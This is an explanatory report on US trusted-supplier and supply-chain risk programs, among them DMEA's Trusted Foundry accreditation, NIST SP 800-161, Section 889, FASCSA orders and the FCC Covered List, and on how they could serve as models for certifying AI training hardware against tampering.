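# US Trusted-Supplier and Supply-Chain Risk Programs as Precedents for Certifying AI Hardware

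## What the programs check and what a certificate would have to say

The US government has several programs for deciding which electronics it will trust. One accredits chip suppliers, one advises buyers on managing risk, and the others ban particular companies or products. Officials designed them for military chips, government computer systems and telephone networks. The concern behind them, that somebody may alter a device before it reaches its owner, applies equally to AI training hardware. That hardware consists of the accelerators, memory, boards, network gear and power equipment in a cluster that trains AI models. Accelerators are chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), that do most of the computation. Anyone who wanted assurance about such a cluster would look for a certificate, which is a statement by a named authority that a defined item or site meets a defined requirement.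 The authority must base the statement on evidence and be able to withdraw it.

### The five programs

The Trusted Foundry program is the oldest. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. In January 2004, defense officials told the managers of their most critical systems to use only trusted foundries for custom chips. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a body within the Department of Defense (DoD), now runs the program. It accredits a supplier after finding that the supplier's site, people and processes meet its criteria for trusted work. According to DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program*, DoD must buy from accredited suppliers when it orders a chip designed, manufactured or tailored for a specific military use.

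The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, has an advisory role. *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith et al., 2022), the current revision of its Special Publication 800-161, explains how organizations can find, assess and reduce the cybersecurity risks that come through their suppliers.

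Congress was blunter in Section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, which bars agencies from buying systems that depend on telecommunications gear from Huawei or ZTE, or on certain equipment from Hytera, Hikvision or Dahua. It also bars them from contracting with a company that itself depends on such gear, even in work unrelated to the government. *Prohibition on Contracting for Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment* (2021), a clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook, carries the ban into contracts.

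The Federal Acquisition Security Council (FASC) can act against suppliers that Congress never named. A senior official of the White House budget office chairs this interagency body, according to the Federal Register. The council recommends orders under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), and one of three officials decides whether to issue them. *FASCSA Order Preparation for the FCEB* (2024), a guide for civilian agencies from CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, explains that an order can require agencies to stop buying a product or buying from a source, or to remove a product from their systems. *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), a post on the legal blog Inside Government Contracts, reported the first public order in September 2025, almost seven years after the Act passed.

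The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) restricts equipment across the whole US market, not only in government purchases. It keeps a Covered List of communications equipment and services that national security agencies have found to pose an unacceptable risk. *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that most electronic devices need an FCC approval, called equipment authorization, before anyone may import or sell them. Equipment on the list cannot get that approval.

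| Program | Began | Who runs it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Foundry program | 2004 | DMEA | Binds DoD when it buys custom military chips |
| NIST SP 800-161 | 2015; revised 2022, updated 2024 | NIST | Guidance for federal agencies, voluntary for everyone else |
| Section 889 | 2018 law; bans from August 2019 and August 2020 | Each agency, through its contracts | Binds agencies and their contractors |
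| FASC | December 2018 | The council recommends; the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence issues orders | Binds agencies; contractors must check and report |
| Covered List | First entries March 2021 | FCC, on findings by national security agencies | Binds anyone who seeks FCC authorization |

### The parts of a training cluster

A training cluster is a large group of servers that work together on one calculation. Its main parts are:

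- Accelerators, which carry out the arithmetic of training.
- Memory, which sits beside each accelerator and holds the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) along with intermediate results.
- Host processors, ordinary server chips that start jobs and feed data to the accelerators.
- Boards, which connect the chips in a server. Each server board usually has a baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets operators control the server remotely.
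- Network gear: cards, switches and cables that let accelerators exchange results. Optical transceivers, pluggable modules that turn electrical signals into light and back, link machines across the building.
- Storage, which keeps the training data and saved copies of the model.
- Power and cooling equipment, often with networked controllers of its own.

Many of these parts have their own processors and firmware, the low-level software stored on the device. The parts come from factories in several countries. An attacker who cannot get at the accelerator may find it easier to reach a transceiver or a management controller.

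### Where someone could tamper

A hardware implant is a malicious change to a chip, board or device during design, manufacture, assembly or transit. Supply chain risk, as federal law defines it, is broader. The Department of Energy's *Part 40* (2026), a model text of purchasing rules, repeats the statutory definition, which covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions or extract data at any stage from design to retirement.

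An AI accelerator could be tampered with during design, fabrication or packaging. Engineers describe its circuit in code, and they commonly buy blocks of that code from other firms. Someone on the team or at a vendor could add a few lines that create a hidden circuit. The design then goes to a foundry, which turns it into masks (the stencils that pattern each layer of the chip) and prints the layers on silicon. Someone with access to the masks could alter transistors, so that the finished chip would differ from the design its owner approved. A packaging plant then joins the silicon to its memory and seals the result in a housing. Someone there could swap one piece of silicon for another or add an extra one.

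Attacks at later stages generally take less skill. An assembly plant solders the accelerator onto a board among many other parts, and a worker could add or replace a component. The plant also loads the first firmware. Altered firmware leaves no physical trace, so an inspector with a microscope would miss it. In transit, a thief or an intelligence service could open the crate, change a part or rewrite the firmware, and reseal the crate. The same opportunities recur after delivery whenever a technician repairs a machine or installs an update.

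DMEA accredits firms for design, mask making, foundry work, packaging and assembly, and testing, as well as the brokers and aggregators who handle chips in between. This accreditation covers most of a chip's route, but not server boards or the loading of their firmware.

### Tampering, counterfeits, flaws and shortages

The programs tend to treat tampering together with other supply-chain problems. Boyens and colleagues give examples in which the supplier of a security chip builds in a backdoor for a future attack and a criminal group puts counterfeit products on the market. In other examples, a contractor reuses vulnerable code without malice, leading to a breach, and ransomware at a supplier three tiers down cuts off a manufacturer's critical components. They sort threats by whether an adversary is behind them, so malware, counterfeits and supply disruption fall under one heading and poor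 quality under another.

DMEA also expects a trusted source both to prevent tampering and to rule out reasonable threats of disruption in supply. In slides from 2022, Chesebrough credits trusted suppliers with reducing tampering and counterfeiting and with keeping old parts available after commercial makers stop making them. In August 2026, DoD cited both a supply chain weakness that could disrupt the economy and a cybersecurity risk to critical infrastructure as reasons for keeping certain foreign-made power inverters off the US market (FCC 2026).

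A purchasing office has good reason to consider these problems together, because any of them can stop a system from working. A certificate against tampering has to treat them separately, because evidence that settles one may be worthless for another. A second factory protects a buyer against shortages but gives an attacker one more site to target. A test for counterfeits establishes that a part came from its stated maker, and the backdoored security chip would pass it because the real maker put the backdoor there. An ordinary design flaw can let an intruder in just as an implant would, but even the most thorough search for tampering would find none, because the device matches its flawed design.

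### Why an AI developer would care

Theft is the more familiar worry, since anyone who copies a model's weights has the model without paying to train it. During training, the weights sit in accelerator memory and updates to them constantly cross the network, so an implant in a network card or management controller might be able to read some of them. The implant would then have to send them out past any monitoring the developer runs, and a large model's weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes or more. A slow leak of passwords or encryption keys would involve much less data and could do as much damage by giving the attacker another way in.

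The other risk is sabotage. A large training run can occupy thousands of accelerators for weeks, and an implant that shut them down would be expensive and obvious. An implant that corrupted a small share of the arithmetic might be worse. The developer could end up with a disappointing model and no clear cause, because accelerators occasionally make silent errors on their own. How much a developer should spend on defending against such attacks depends on its likely attackers, and published security levels for AI developers grade defenses on that basis.

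### Four things to examine

The quickest check is who made the item. Section 889 uses this check, as did the Covered List in its first years. In December 2025 the FCC began listing whole categories of foreign-made products, such as drones and consumer routers, regardless of who made them. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) examines this shift away from listing particular high-risk suppliers. Since October 13, 2026, the FCC has also checked the components inside products. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) describes how the agency blocked two products because they contained chips from a Huawei subsidiary. Checking the maker's name requires no laboratory and can be done across a national market. Its value depends on how well a maker's identity or location predicts tampering, and it doesn't protect against an attacker who has infiltrated a reputable firm.

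Examining how the maker works takes longer. Inspectors look at who has access to the production line, how the firm vets its staff and what happens to rejected parts. DMEA describes trust as confidence gained by "assessing the integrity of the people and processes" behind a component. Good controls make an attack at that site harder, and inspectors can see them in place, but the inspection does not include opening any chips.

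The paper trail consists of purchase orders, shipping records, serial numbers and custody logs, which show who held an item at each step. DMEA requires trusted sources to provide an assured chain of custody. These records expose gaps, such as a week when nobody can account for a crate. They offer little protection against a careful forger or anyone who swaps the goods and keeps the genuine papers.

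Only examining the item itself yields direct evidence about it. Technicians can X-ray a board, measure a chip's electrical behavior, or compare a device's firmware with the copy its maker released. Some devices can also produce an attestation, a cryptographic report of their identity and the firmware they run. But the most revealing inspections of a chip destroy it, and an attestation is only as trustworthy as the circuit that produces it. Testing also has to check for the relevant problem. For example, laboratories test electronic devices before they receive FCC equipment authorization, but mainly for radio emissions.

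### Five questions for any certificate

With a certificate, an organization vouches for the result of an examination. Five questions help in judging how far to rely on its statement. An electrical safety mark on a kettle, such as the one from the American testing company UL, can illustrate each question.

When UL certifies a kettle, it claims that the kettle meets a published standard on hazards such as electric shock and fire, not that it will last. A certificate for an accelerator needs to be equally precise. Nobody can test whether a device is "secure", so the certificate should make a claim that a technician can test, such as that the firmware matches a particular release.

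A certificate would have to say which items or sites it covers. UL's mark covers a model made at certain factories, and UL does not test every unit. That is usually enough for electrical faults, because units of the same design tend to share them. But an attacker can alter one crate in a thousand, so a certificate against tampering in transit would have to cover individual units, identified by serial number or something similar. DMEA's accreditation applies to suppliers and Section 889 applies to companies, so neither covers individual units.

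UL bases its certification on tests in which its engineers try to make samples overheat or fail. This works because a defect such as a loose wire isn't designed to evade testing. A hardware implant can be designed to lie dormant until triggered, in which case a clean test result proves much less.

Compliance can be checked by an outside body or declared by the supplier. UL is independent of the kettle's maker, although the maker pays for the test. A European kettle normally carries the CE mark based on a self-declaration, which is the manufacturer's own statement that it complies, with no outside check required before others accept it. US programs divide in the same way. DMEA examines suppliers itself. Under Section 889, a contractor makes a "reasonable inquiry" into information it already has, and the FAR clause expressly exempts it from any internal or third-party audit. Applicants for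 FCC authorization certify for themselves that their equipment is not on the Covered List.

*How does the certifier keep the statement current, or withdraw it?* UL's inspectors return to the factory unannounced, and UL can stop a maker from using the mark, but kettles already in people's homes keep it. The US programs handle equipment already in use differently. After a FASCSA order, according to Inside Government Contracts, contractors with the relevant clause must review what they have supplied or used and report any banned product. The FCC can change its list quickly. It listed foreign-made power inverters on July 28, 2026, and by August 20 it had rewritten the definition to add inverters with wired connections and drop those that do not feed the utility grid. But devices it authorized before a listing generally stay lawful to import and sell, as Morrison Foerster notes, so a new listing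 mainly affects new models.

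## The Trusted Foundry and DMEA's accreditation of chip suppliers

Under the Trusted Foundry program, DoD relies on a judgment about suppliers' people and how they work, without opening every chip. Supporters can point to a clean record over more than fifteen years. Critics, including some senior DoD officials, object that the program no longer covers the most advanced chips.

### From one factory to a list of suppliers

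The US government once had its own chip factory, which National Semiconductor ran on secured federal property to make chips only for government use. According to *Trusted Access to Microelectronics* (Glum, 2024), the plant closed because it cost too much to run and upgrade without commercial orders, and its technology had become obsolete. Glum is a former director of DMEA, so he knows the program firsthand and has some reason to defend it.

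Officials then decided to pay for access to foundries owned by others. According to the Defense Acquisition University page *Trusted IC Supplier Accreditation Program* (2011), in October 2003 the Office of the Secretary of Defense issued the Defense Trusted Integrated Circuits Strategy, which made trust a minimum need for DoD. Guidance on trusted foundries followed in January 2004.

That year the intelligence agencies signed two contracts with IBM, which had one of the most advanced chip factories in the country. One bought access, including places on multi-project wafers, which are silicon discs printed with chips for several customers at once so that those with small orders can split the cost. The other paid IBM for security. The Trusted Access Program Office (TAPO), part of the intelligence community, managed both, and DoD paid part of the cost through DMEA.

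A secure foundry protects a chip only while it is in the foundry, so around 2007 DMEA began to accredit and audit other companies involved in producing chips, such as design houses and packaging plants. In 2016 the intelligence agencies handed the whole program to DoD, and TAPO became part of DMEA. People still call it the Trusted Foundry program, which Glum considers a misnomer because most of the accredited firms are not foundries.

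### The case for vetting the maker

DMEA's focus on people and processes carries over into the Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), an instruction to all parts of the department. It describes accredited suppliers as sufficiently trustworthy based on evidence about "the integrity of the associated people and processes". But it defines trusted microelectronics as chips that work as intended and contain no exploitable vulnerabilities. Justifying the program therefore requires explaining why DMEA's findings about the people who produce a chip are a good guide to whether the chip meets that definition.

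The Trusted Foundry program and DMEA's accreditation of suppliers aim to control who has the chance to tamper with a chip, because tampering is hard to find afterwards. Chesebrough (2022), in *Building Hardware Assurance with Trusted Suppliers*, a talk by a contractor who handles outreach for DMEA, quotes William Lynn, who wrote as deputy secretary of defense that tampering is "almost impossible to detect and even harder to eradicate". The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises DoD, similarly concluded in a 2005 report on the supply of high-performance chips that DoD could not rely on electrical tests or reverse engineering to reveal unwanted changes in a military chip.

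Custom chips make it easier to target the military than mass-market chips do. When a factory makes a processor for millions of customers, an attacker who alters it cannot easily choose which buyer to hit, and any of those customers might notice. A chip designed for one missile goes to one customer, so an attacker on the production line could alter the whole batch and reach only military targets. Glum similarly argues that suppliers in hostile countries might be especially tempted to tamper with chips that only defense systems use.

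Secrecy is another reason, since the design of a custom chip can reveal what a weapon does and how to defeat it. Testing a finished chip, however thoroughly, cannot show whether a worker copied the design files. The only precautions are vetting the workers, locking up the files and recording who opens them. DMEA therefore expects trusted sources to protect chips against reverse engineering as well as tampering.

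Vetting is also quicker, at least for the buyer, because DMEA does it before production starts and one accreditation serves every weapons program that uses the supplier. Glum says that reviewing each part after delivery instead could delay a program by years. Accreditation particularly helps smaller programs, which rarely have their own laboratories or specialists.

Finally, supporters cite the program's record. Glum reports that in over fifteen years no known malicious part has come from an accredited supplier. This counts in the program's favor, but how much depends on how thoroughly anyone looked. A dormant implant could go unnoticed, and the program itself assumes that such implants are very difficult to find. Glum gives neither the number of chips that laboratories had taken apart nor a comparable figure for unaccredited suppliers, either of which would make the claim more informative.

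### How a supplier becomes accredited

A company applies for accreditation of particular services at a particular site. Mercury Systems, which builds electronics for the military, had accreditation for its Phoenix plant as a broker and for packaging, assembly and test, but needed a new one for design work at Chelmsford, Massachusetts, according to Global Military Communications' *US Department of Defense expands Mercury Systems Trusted Supplier accreditation* (2017). Accreditation can also be limited to a single manufacturing process. Sandia National Laboratories, a government nuclear weapons laboratory, already had accreditation for chip design when DMEA extended it to manufacturing, and the extension applies to only one process, according to Sandia's *Sandia receives DoD 'trusted foundry' accreditation*.

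Most applicants have been large defense contractors or chip companies. Some accredited firms are aggregators, which combine small orders from several programs to fill a wafer. Others convert design files into the instructions for making masks, or carry out extra steps on finished wafers before packaging. A weapons program may need four or five accredited suppliers to get one chip made.

DMEA considers who owns a supplier. Under the accreditation model that Glum describes, a supplier had to be fully owned and operating in one of the intelligence-sharing "five-eyes" countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). A company with other foreign owners can sometimes qualify by separating ownership from control, as GlobalFoundries later did when its owners accepted a proxy board of approved US citizens to run the American business.

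The Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024), or DoD Instruction 5200.44, makes the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency responsible for security clearances. A facility clearance allows a company to hold classified information at a site, and an individual receives a personnel clearance after a background investigation. Companies usually need a classified contract to get either, but under the instruction the agency also grants clearances when DMEA requests them to accredit a supplier.

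DMEA then evaluates how the site works, using criteria that Glum describes as well defined and auditable. Announcements by accredited companies give some idea of what inspectors want to see. GlobalFoundries had to show that it had the security processes, equipment and oversight to receive sensitive information and make chips without compromising them, Semiconductor Digest reported. SkyWater, a Minnesota chip manufacturer, describes rigorous evaluations of the integrity of its personnel and procedures. A supplier also has to maintain a chain of custody, accounting for masks, wafers and rejected chips as they move through the plant and on to the next firm.

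DMEA assigns each supplier it accredits a category. Companies advertise Category 1A, which Sandia describes as requiring the most stringent protection measures. Sandia's accreditation covers both classified and unclassified chips.

A chip from an accredited factory is not necessarily a trusted chip. These factories also serve ordinary commercial customers, and they apply their secure procedures, known as the Trusted Flow, only to orders that call for them. Chesebrough advises buyers to request the Trusted Flow explicitly at every stage. A program office that bought from an accredited foundry but forgot to request it, or sent the finished wafers to an unaccredited packaging plant, would not have the protection that accreditation is meant to provide.

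### When DoD must use an accredited supplier

The Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2012), the first version of Instruction 5200.44, aimed to reduce the risk of sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". DMEA's website still quotes the rule on custom military chips as it stood before the 2024 revision.

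The current text, in force since February 2024, keeps the rule and states an exception. If no trusted supplier is available, the head of the military department or defense agency concerned may approve another source after considering the risks. This includes considering vulnerability tests and intelligence assessments of the supplier. The rule mainly covers national security systems, systems whose failure would have a high impact, and systems critical to military or intelligence missions. Examples include nuclear command systems, missile defense and military satellites.

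The instruction requires accredited suppliers only for custom chips. A guidance computer may contain one chip that DoD ordered specially and dozens that anyone can buy from a catalog. The instruction also directs program offices to analyze the risks of the other critical components, but it does not require those components to come from accredited suppliers. The requirement would therefore not cover an AI accelerator that its maker sells to any buyer.

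In October 2014 the Department of Defense (2014) told an engineering conference that, by its estimate, custom chips bought through trusted suppliers made up about 10 percent of its logic-bearing chips, meaning those that process data. Its flagship program for trusted chips therefore left about 90 percent of the logic chips in its systems to other safeguards. The figure is twelve years old, and it doesn't reflect importance, since a single custom chip may hold the secrets of an entire weapon. The presenters also warned that weaknesses in the supply chain could let an attacker insert malicious logic.

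### What the accredited suppliers can make

The list of suppliers has grown. An undated Trusted Foundry Program page gives 49, Chesebrough counted 80 in September 2022, and Glum, citing DMEA's 2023 list, gives 81. Only some of these suppliers are foundries, and only a few of the foundries make anything close to modern chips.

Engineers label each generation of chip manufacturing with a size in nanometers (nm), or billionths of a meter, and a smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area. Sandia's accredited process is 0.35 micrometers, or 350 nm, which commercial manufacturers introduced in the mid-1990s. It remains useful because larger transistors match each other better in analog circuits and are more likely to keep working under extreme temperatures, shock and radiation. Weapons also stay in service for decades, so DoD has to replace their chips long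 after commercial makers have moved to newer processes.

GlobalFoundries has the most advanced accredited process. DMEA accredited the company's factory in Malta, New York, in 2023 (Electronics360, *GlobalFoundries becomes DoD trusted supplier*, June 1, 2023). The accreditation extends to chips made at 12 nm. Nicholas Martin, then DMEA's director, said it would give DoD access to the most advanced process for custom chips at any accredited supplier. GlobalFoundries also makes trusted chips in Vermont.

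More recent accreditations have widened the range of services without moving to smaller process nodes. In October 2024, onsemi received Category 1A status for its factory in East Fishkill, New York. I-Connect007's *onsemi East Fishkill Fab Accredited as Trusted Foundry by Department of Defense* (2024) describes a plant that makes power chips and image sensors. The same year, SkyWater obtained the status for its packaging operation in Florida. Very little advanced packaging takes place in the United States, and a trusted foundry is of limited use if its wafers must be sent across the Pacific for packaging.

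### How the program lost the leading edge

IBM's factories were losing money by 2014, and the company agreed to pay GlobalFoundries to take them over. GlobalFoundries had major investors from the United Arab Emirates, so the deal needed approval from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases on security grounds. The committee required the trusted contracts to continue under GlobalFoundries' American subsidiary and its proxy board.

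The safeguards preserved the arrangement, but the sale showed how much DoD depended on one company's business decisions. In October 2015, a few months after the sale closed, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, testified that DoD's future access to trusted leading-edge chips was uncertain because of manufacturing costs, the globalization of supply chains and market trends. In May 2016, NDIA, a defense industry association, started a working group on the problem and observed that potential adversaries had in some cases become major suppliers of the technology on which US forces relied.

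In 2018, GlobalFoundries stopped work on its 7 nm process and decided to stay at 12 nm and above, because going further would have cost billions of dollars. TAPO could no longer offer DoD trusted chips from the newest generation. The companies still at the leading edge manufactured mainly in Taiwan and South Korea, outside the Five Eyes countries to which accreditation was limited.

In May 2020, the senior DoD research official responsible for modernization declared the trusted foundry model a failure at an industry event, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022). Officials explained to the inspectors why no state-of-the-art factory had accreditation. Such a factory has to recruit highly specialized engineers from around the world, but rules on military technology restrict what foreign nationals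 may see. A factory that accepted DoD's conditions would struggle to compete for commercial customers, and without those customers it could not afford new equipment. The factories that did accept were therefore drifting toward obsolete technology.

Officials also argued that changes in chip design had made the policy outdated. Designers can now order a largely generic chip and program the sensitive functions into it after it leaves the factory, so the foundry never learns them. This protects secrecy well but is weaker against tampering, because someone in the foundry could still alter the generic chip, though they would know less about what to target.

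In April 2022 DoD's deputy under secretary for research and engineering disputed the verdict of failure, complaining that the inspectors had mischaracterized the trusted foundry model's effectiveness. He also said DoD could not plan a transition to a new method until someone had proved that it gave enough protection. The inspectors replied that they had taken no position on how well either model worked. They also quoted documents that officials had given them at the start, which described DMEA's criteria as "facility-centric" and the certification approach as one that DoD was phasing out.

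The two sides were largely judging the program by different standards. Glum's claim of a clean record is about whether anyone has slipped a bad chip into the program, and nothing in the inspectors' account contradicts it, while the charge of failure is about whether the program can supply the chips designers want. But the supply problem also becomes a security problem once DoD programs look elsewhere for modern chips, because the vetting then covers a shrinking share of the chips DoD uses.

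### DoD's reply

DoD kept the accreditation requirement in the 2024 revision of Instruction 5200.44, then made accreditation one option among several in the June 2025 instruction. The 2025 instruction lets DoD organizations use accredited suppliers, "evidence-based assurance", or risk-based methods approved by their own heads, depending on what is available and suitable. Evidence-based assurance is a reasoned case that draws on data such as test results, and it is part of DoD's wider move toward examining the chips themselves. Using an accredited supplier counts as one piece of evidence in that case. Programs that want a custom chip must still use an accredited supplier if one can make it.

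DoD and the Commerce Department also tried to secure access to a leading-edge factory. In September 2024 the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, for a program called Secure Enclave. The program was meant to expand Intel's capacity to make advanced chips in the United States for defense and intelligence users. In August 2025 Intel announced that the government would take a stake of about 10 percent in the company, funded in part with $3.2 billion awarded for Secure Enclave, and said that it would continue to meet its obligations under the program. The funding addresses access, the weakest part of the old model, but DMEA would still need to examine Intel's staff and processes separately to decide whether they meet its requirements.

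Glum would rather adapt the accreditation. He argues that modern factories are so automated that DMEA could build "light touch" security into ordinary commercial production, without a separate line for trusted work, and he says suitable protocols already exist. He would add several tiers of trust, citing the Department of Defense's *Assured Microelectronics Policy* (2014), a report to Congress. He would also let DMEA accredit firms in allied countries beyond the Five Eyes and require operators of critical infrastructure to buy from accredited suppliers. The proposal might bring back the leading-edge factories, but only by relaxing some of the conditions that made accreditation demanding, such as dedicated facilities and close control over ownership. Its success would depend on whether automation leaves fewer people with the opportunity to tamper. Automation also gives more power to those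 who control the software, and they might be easier to overlook than workers on the production line.

### Accreditation as a certificate

The certificate that DMEA awarded to BAE Systems, *Microelectronics Trusted Source* (2018), "expresses the confidence of the Department of Defense" in the company's ability to deliver trusted goods and services. This is a claim about the company's future conduct, so testing a chip cannot confirm it, though inspectors can check the conditions behind it, such as whether everyone with access to the masks has a clearance. The certificate ties Category 1A to the top level of a DoD scale for the importance of computer systems, which comes from an instruction that DoD had already replaced in 2014.

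The certificate lists no batch or serial numbers, so a buyer checking whether a particular chip is trusted has to link it to the certificate through the order, the Trusted Flow and the custody records. A gap in those records breaks the link even if the accreditation is valid. This matters most for chips that pass through several companies, each with its own certificate.

The evidence for accreditation consists of background investigations, ownership reviews and audits of procedures. It is good evidence against an outsider who wants to bribe a technician or steal a mask, but much weaker against a cleared insider. Robert Hanssen sold American secrets to Moscow for two decades while working in FBI counterintelligence with the required clearances. Background checks also do not reveal a fault that honest people pass along unknowingly, such as a hidden circuit in design code licensed from another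 firm.

Accreditation is more independent than programs that accept a company's word, because one government agency investigates the people and another examines the site. However, DMEA is not entirely disinterested. TAPO, the office that accredits suppliers, is also responsible for securing DoD's access to them, and it buys from GlobalFoundries under special contracts. Withdrawing the accreditation at Malta would leave DoD without its most advanced trusted process. DMEA also has its own chip factory, and in October 2016 the Trusted Foundry Program listed DMEA itself as an accredited supplier.

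DMEA reviews accreditations every year, as Instruction 5200.44 requires, and the BAE certificate ran for two years before renewal. A change of ownership can also prompt a review. SkyWater's Minnesota factory first received Category 1A status in 2010 and had to obtain it again in 2017, when SkyWater became a separate company. These checks keep the list of suppliers reasonably up to date, but chips remain in weapons long after a review. Instruction 5200.44 requires DoD organizations to report any supply chain attack they discover or suspect to the department's intelligence office and the National Security Agency. It does not specify what should happen to chips already in service if their maker loses its accreditation.

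## NIST SP 800-161 and risk management by the buyer

In SP 800-161, NIST advises buyers to make their own judgment about each purchase and to keep revising it. A weapons program that buys from an accredited chip supplier relies instead on a judgment that DMEA has already made for every customer. SP 800-161 contains no list of approved suppliers or parts, and NIST does not issue certificates under it or inspect anyone to see whether they follow it.

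### The case against a permanent verdict

Whether a part is safe enough depends partly on where it is used. A network card with a hidden weakness may do little harm in a public library, but in a training cluster it could expose a model's weights. Boyens and colleagues describe risk assessments as "highly dependent on the operating environment and use case". The card's maker knows how it was built but usually doesn't know who will install it or what an attacker could gain by compromising it.

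An assessment also goes out of date as suppliers change owners, move production and issue new firmware. A device that passed inspection on delivery may be running different code a month later. Boyens and colleagues warn that it can take years for anyone to discover or exploit a weakness in the supply chain. Even after a breach, investigators may struggle to tell whether a supplier caused it. They therefore recommend inspecting critical equipment before use and periodically afterwards.

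Nobody can see the whole supply chain. A buyer may know its direct supplier well, but it knows less about each successive supplier up the chain. Commercial makers also design for a global market, not for the threats one customer faces. The buyer bears the consequences if something goes wrong, so Boyens and colleagues place responsibility with the head of the buying organization. Federal agencies can hire outsiders to do research, but they must decide for themselves how to respond to a risk.

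Thorough checks are expensive. Suppliers may raise their prices to cover extra testing and paperwork, or decline to bid because they fear exposing trade secrets, which leaves the buyer with fewer choices. A single standard for all electronics would probably be too strict for a keyboard and too lax for an accelerator. SP 800-161 advises buyers to concentrate on the parts whose failure would do the most damage and to accept that some risk will remain.

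The buyer often knows much less than the supplier, which weakens this argument. A company ordering a hundred thousand accelerators might persuade the maker to open its records, but a small agency ordering fifty probably could not. Leaving the work to buyers also duplicates it. Boyens and colleagues acknowledge that customers may overwhelm a supplier with assessments and impose conflicting requirements.

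NIST SP 800-161 suggests reducing the burden of assessment by reusing existing evidence, such as DMEA's accreditation or a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. It cautions that an earlier audit may not cover a supplier's new product. Certificates are thus compatible with risk management by the buyer, who can weigh them as evidence, but this depends on somebody producing good evidence.

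### Three levels and twenty families of controls

NIST revised SP 800-161 in May 2022, partly in response to a 2021 executive order on cybersecurity. NIST says the revision is mainly for people who buy and use technology. The November 2024 update was modest. According to NIST's announcement, it clarified points about vulnerability reports and lists of software components, and corrected errors such as misnumbered controls. In late 2026, the news list on NIST's *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management* page showed no newer revision.

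The guidance divides the work among three levels of an organization. Suppose a government agency wants to buy a training cluster:

- At the enterprise level, the agency's leaders set a policy and decide how much risk they will tolerate.
- At the mission and business process level, the managers of the research program adapt that policy to their own work. They might decide, for example, that nobody may service the cluster remotely.
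- At the operational level, engineers and contracting staff write a plan for this particular cluster, covering which safeguards apply and who is responsible for each.

Staff at each level report to the level above. This matters because the person who orders optical transceivers may not know how sensitive the cluster is, while the leaders who do know may be unfamiliar with the component.

The safeguards are called controls. NIST keeps a general catalog of them for computer systems, SP 800-53, in which a control might limit who can log in or require a backup. Boyens and colleagues picked out the controls that bear on supply chains, explained how to apply them, and added two of their own, one of which calls for an inventory of direct suppliers showing how critical each one is. The controls fall into 20 families, such as access control, maintenance and physical protection. One family deals specifically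 with supply chain risk, and NIST added it to the general catalog in the 2020 edition. Some controls are marked for "flow down", meaning that a contractor should impose them on its subcontractors.

NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, but FASCSA requires federal agencies to assess supply chain risk when they buy or use information technology, and to do so consistently with that guidance. The guidance does not automatically apply to national security systems, for which other officials set the rules.

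Even an agency cannot comply with SP 800-161 (Boyens et al.) as a whole. The publication tells buyers to select the controls that matter for the product rather than write a general demand for compliance into a contract. A supplier that advertises itself as compliant therefore tells its customers very little unless it also states which controls it applied, to which product, and who checked.

### Scoring a supplier

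In the five-step assessment, the buyer gathers information, analyzes the threat, the vulnerability and the potential impact, and decides how to respond. The guidance includes a questionnaire that buyers can adapt for the first step. NIST has hosted a fillable version of the questionnaire by Boyens and colleagues since December 2025.

The buyer answers most of the early questions, which concern its own situation. These include whether the product has root access (full administrative control) to a network or sensitive system, whether a compromise could cause the system to fail, and how hard it would be to switch suppliers.

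The questions most directly about tampering come later. They cover whether finished parts are ever left unattended, whether the supplier monitors the people who handle the product, and how the manufacturer keeps malicious blocks of design code out of its chips. The form assigns all of them to the supplier or the manufacturer, and the supplier even answers whether anybody has verified its ownership.

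The buyer then rates the threat and the vulnerability on a four-point scale from low to critical, and a grid combines the two ratings into a likelihood. A second grid combines the likelihood with the impact:

| Impact | Attack unlikely | Attack moderately likely | Attack highly likely | Attack very likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High |
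| High | Moderate | High | High | Critical |
| Critical | High | High | Critical | Critical |

An intruder who controlled the baseboard management controllers in a training cluster could disable or spy on every server, so a buyer might reasonably rate the impact as critical. If the buyer rated the threat high and the vulnerability low, the first grid would give a likelihood of "moderately likely" and the second would give a high overall risk. Better answers from the supplier could lower the likelihood to "unlikely", but the overall risk would still be high, because that is the lowest score a part with a critical impact can get.

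This fits the view that no critical part is ever simply safe. It also means the score can't serve as a pass mark, because a carefully made controller and a mediocre one may both be rated high. The buyer can tell them apart only from the detail in the file, and still has to decide whether to accept the risk, add safeguards or look elsewhere.

The score also combines tampering with other risks. Boyens and colleagues illustrate a high threat with a drought that makes forest fires likely near an important site. They note that FASCSA's definition of supply chain risk, unlike theirs, covers only deliberate harm. A reader who saw only the final score could not tell whether the assessor was worried about espionage or a natural disaster. To make assessments easier to compare, they give federal agencies a common set of risk factors to consider for critical purchases and a minimum standard for documenting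 the findings.

For buyers with less time, there is now a shorter guide. Boyens, McWhite and Calloway (2026), in *NIST Cybersecurity Supply Chain Management*, also known as SP 1326, list five things to look into before signing a contract:

- foreign ownership, control or influence
- provenance, meaning where the product came from and who has handled it
- resilience
- basic cybersecurity practices
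- the tiers of suppliers behind the supplier

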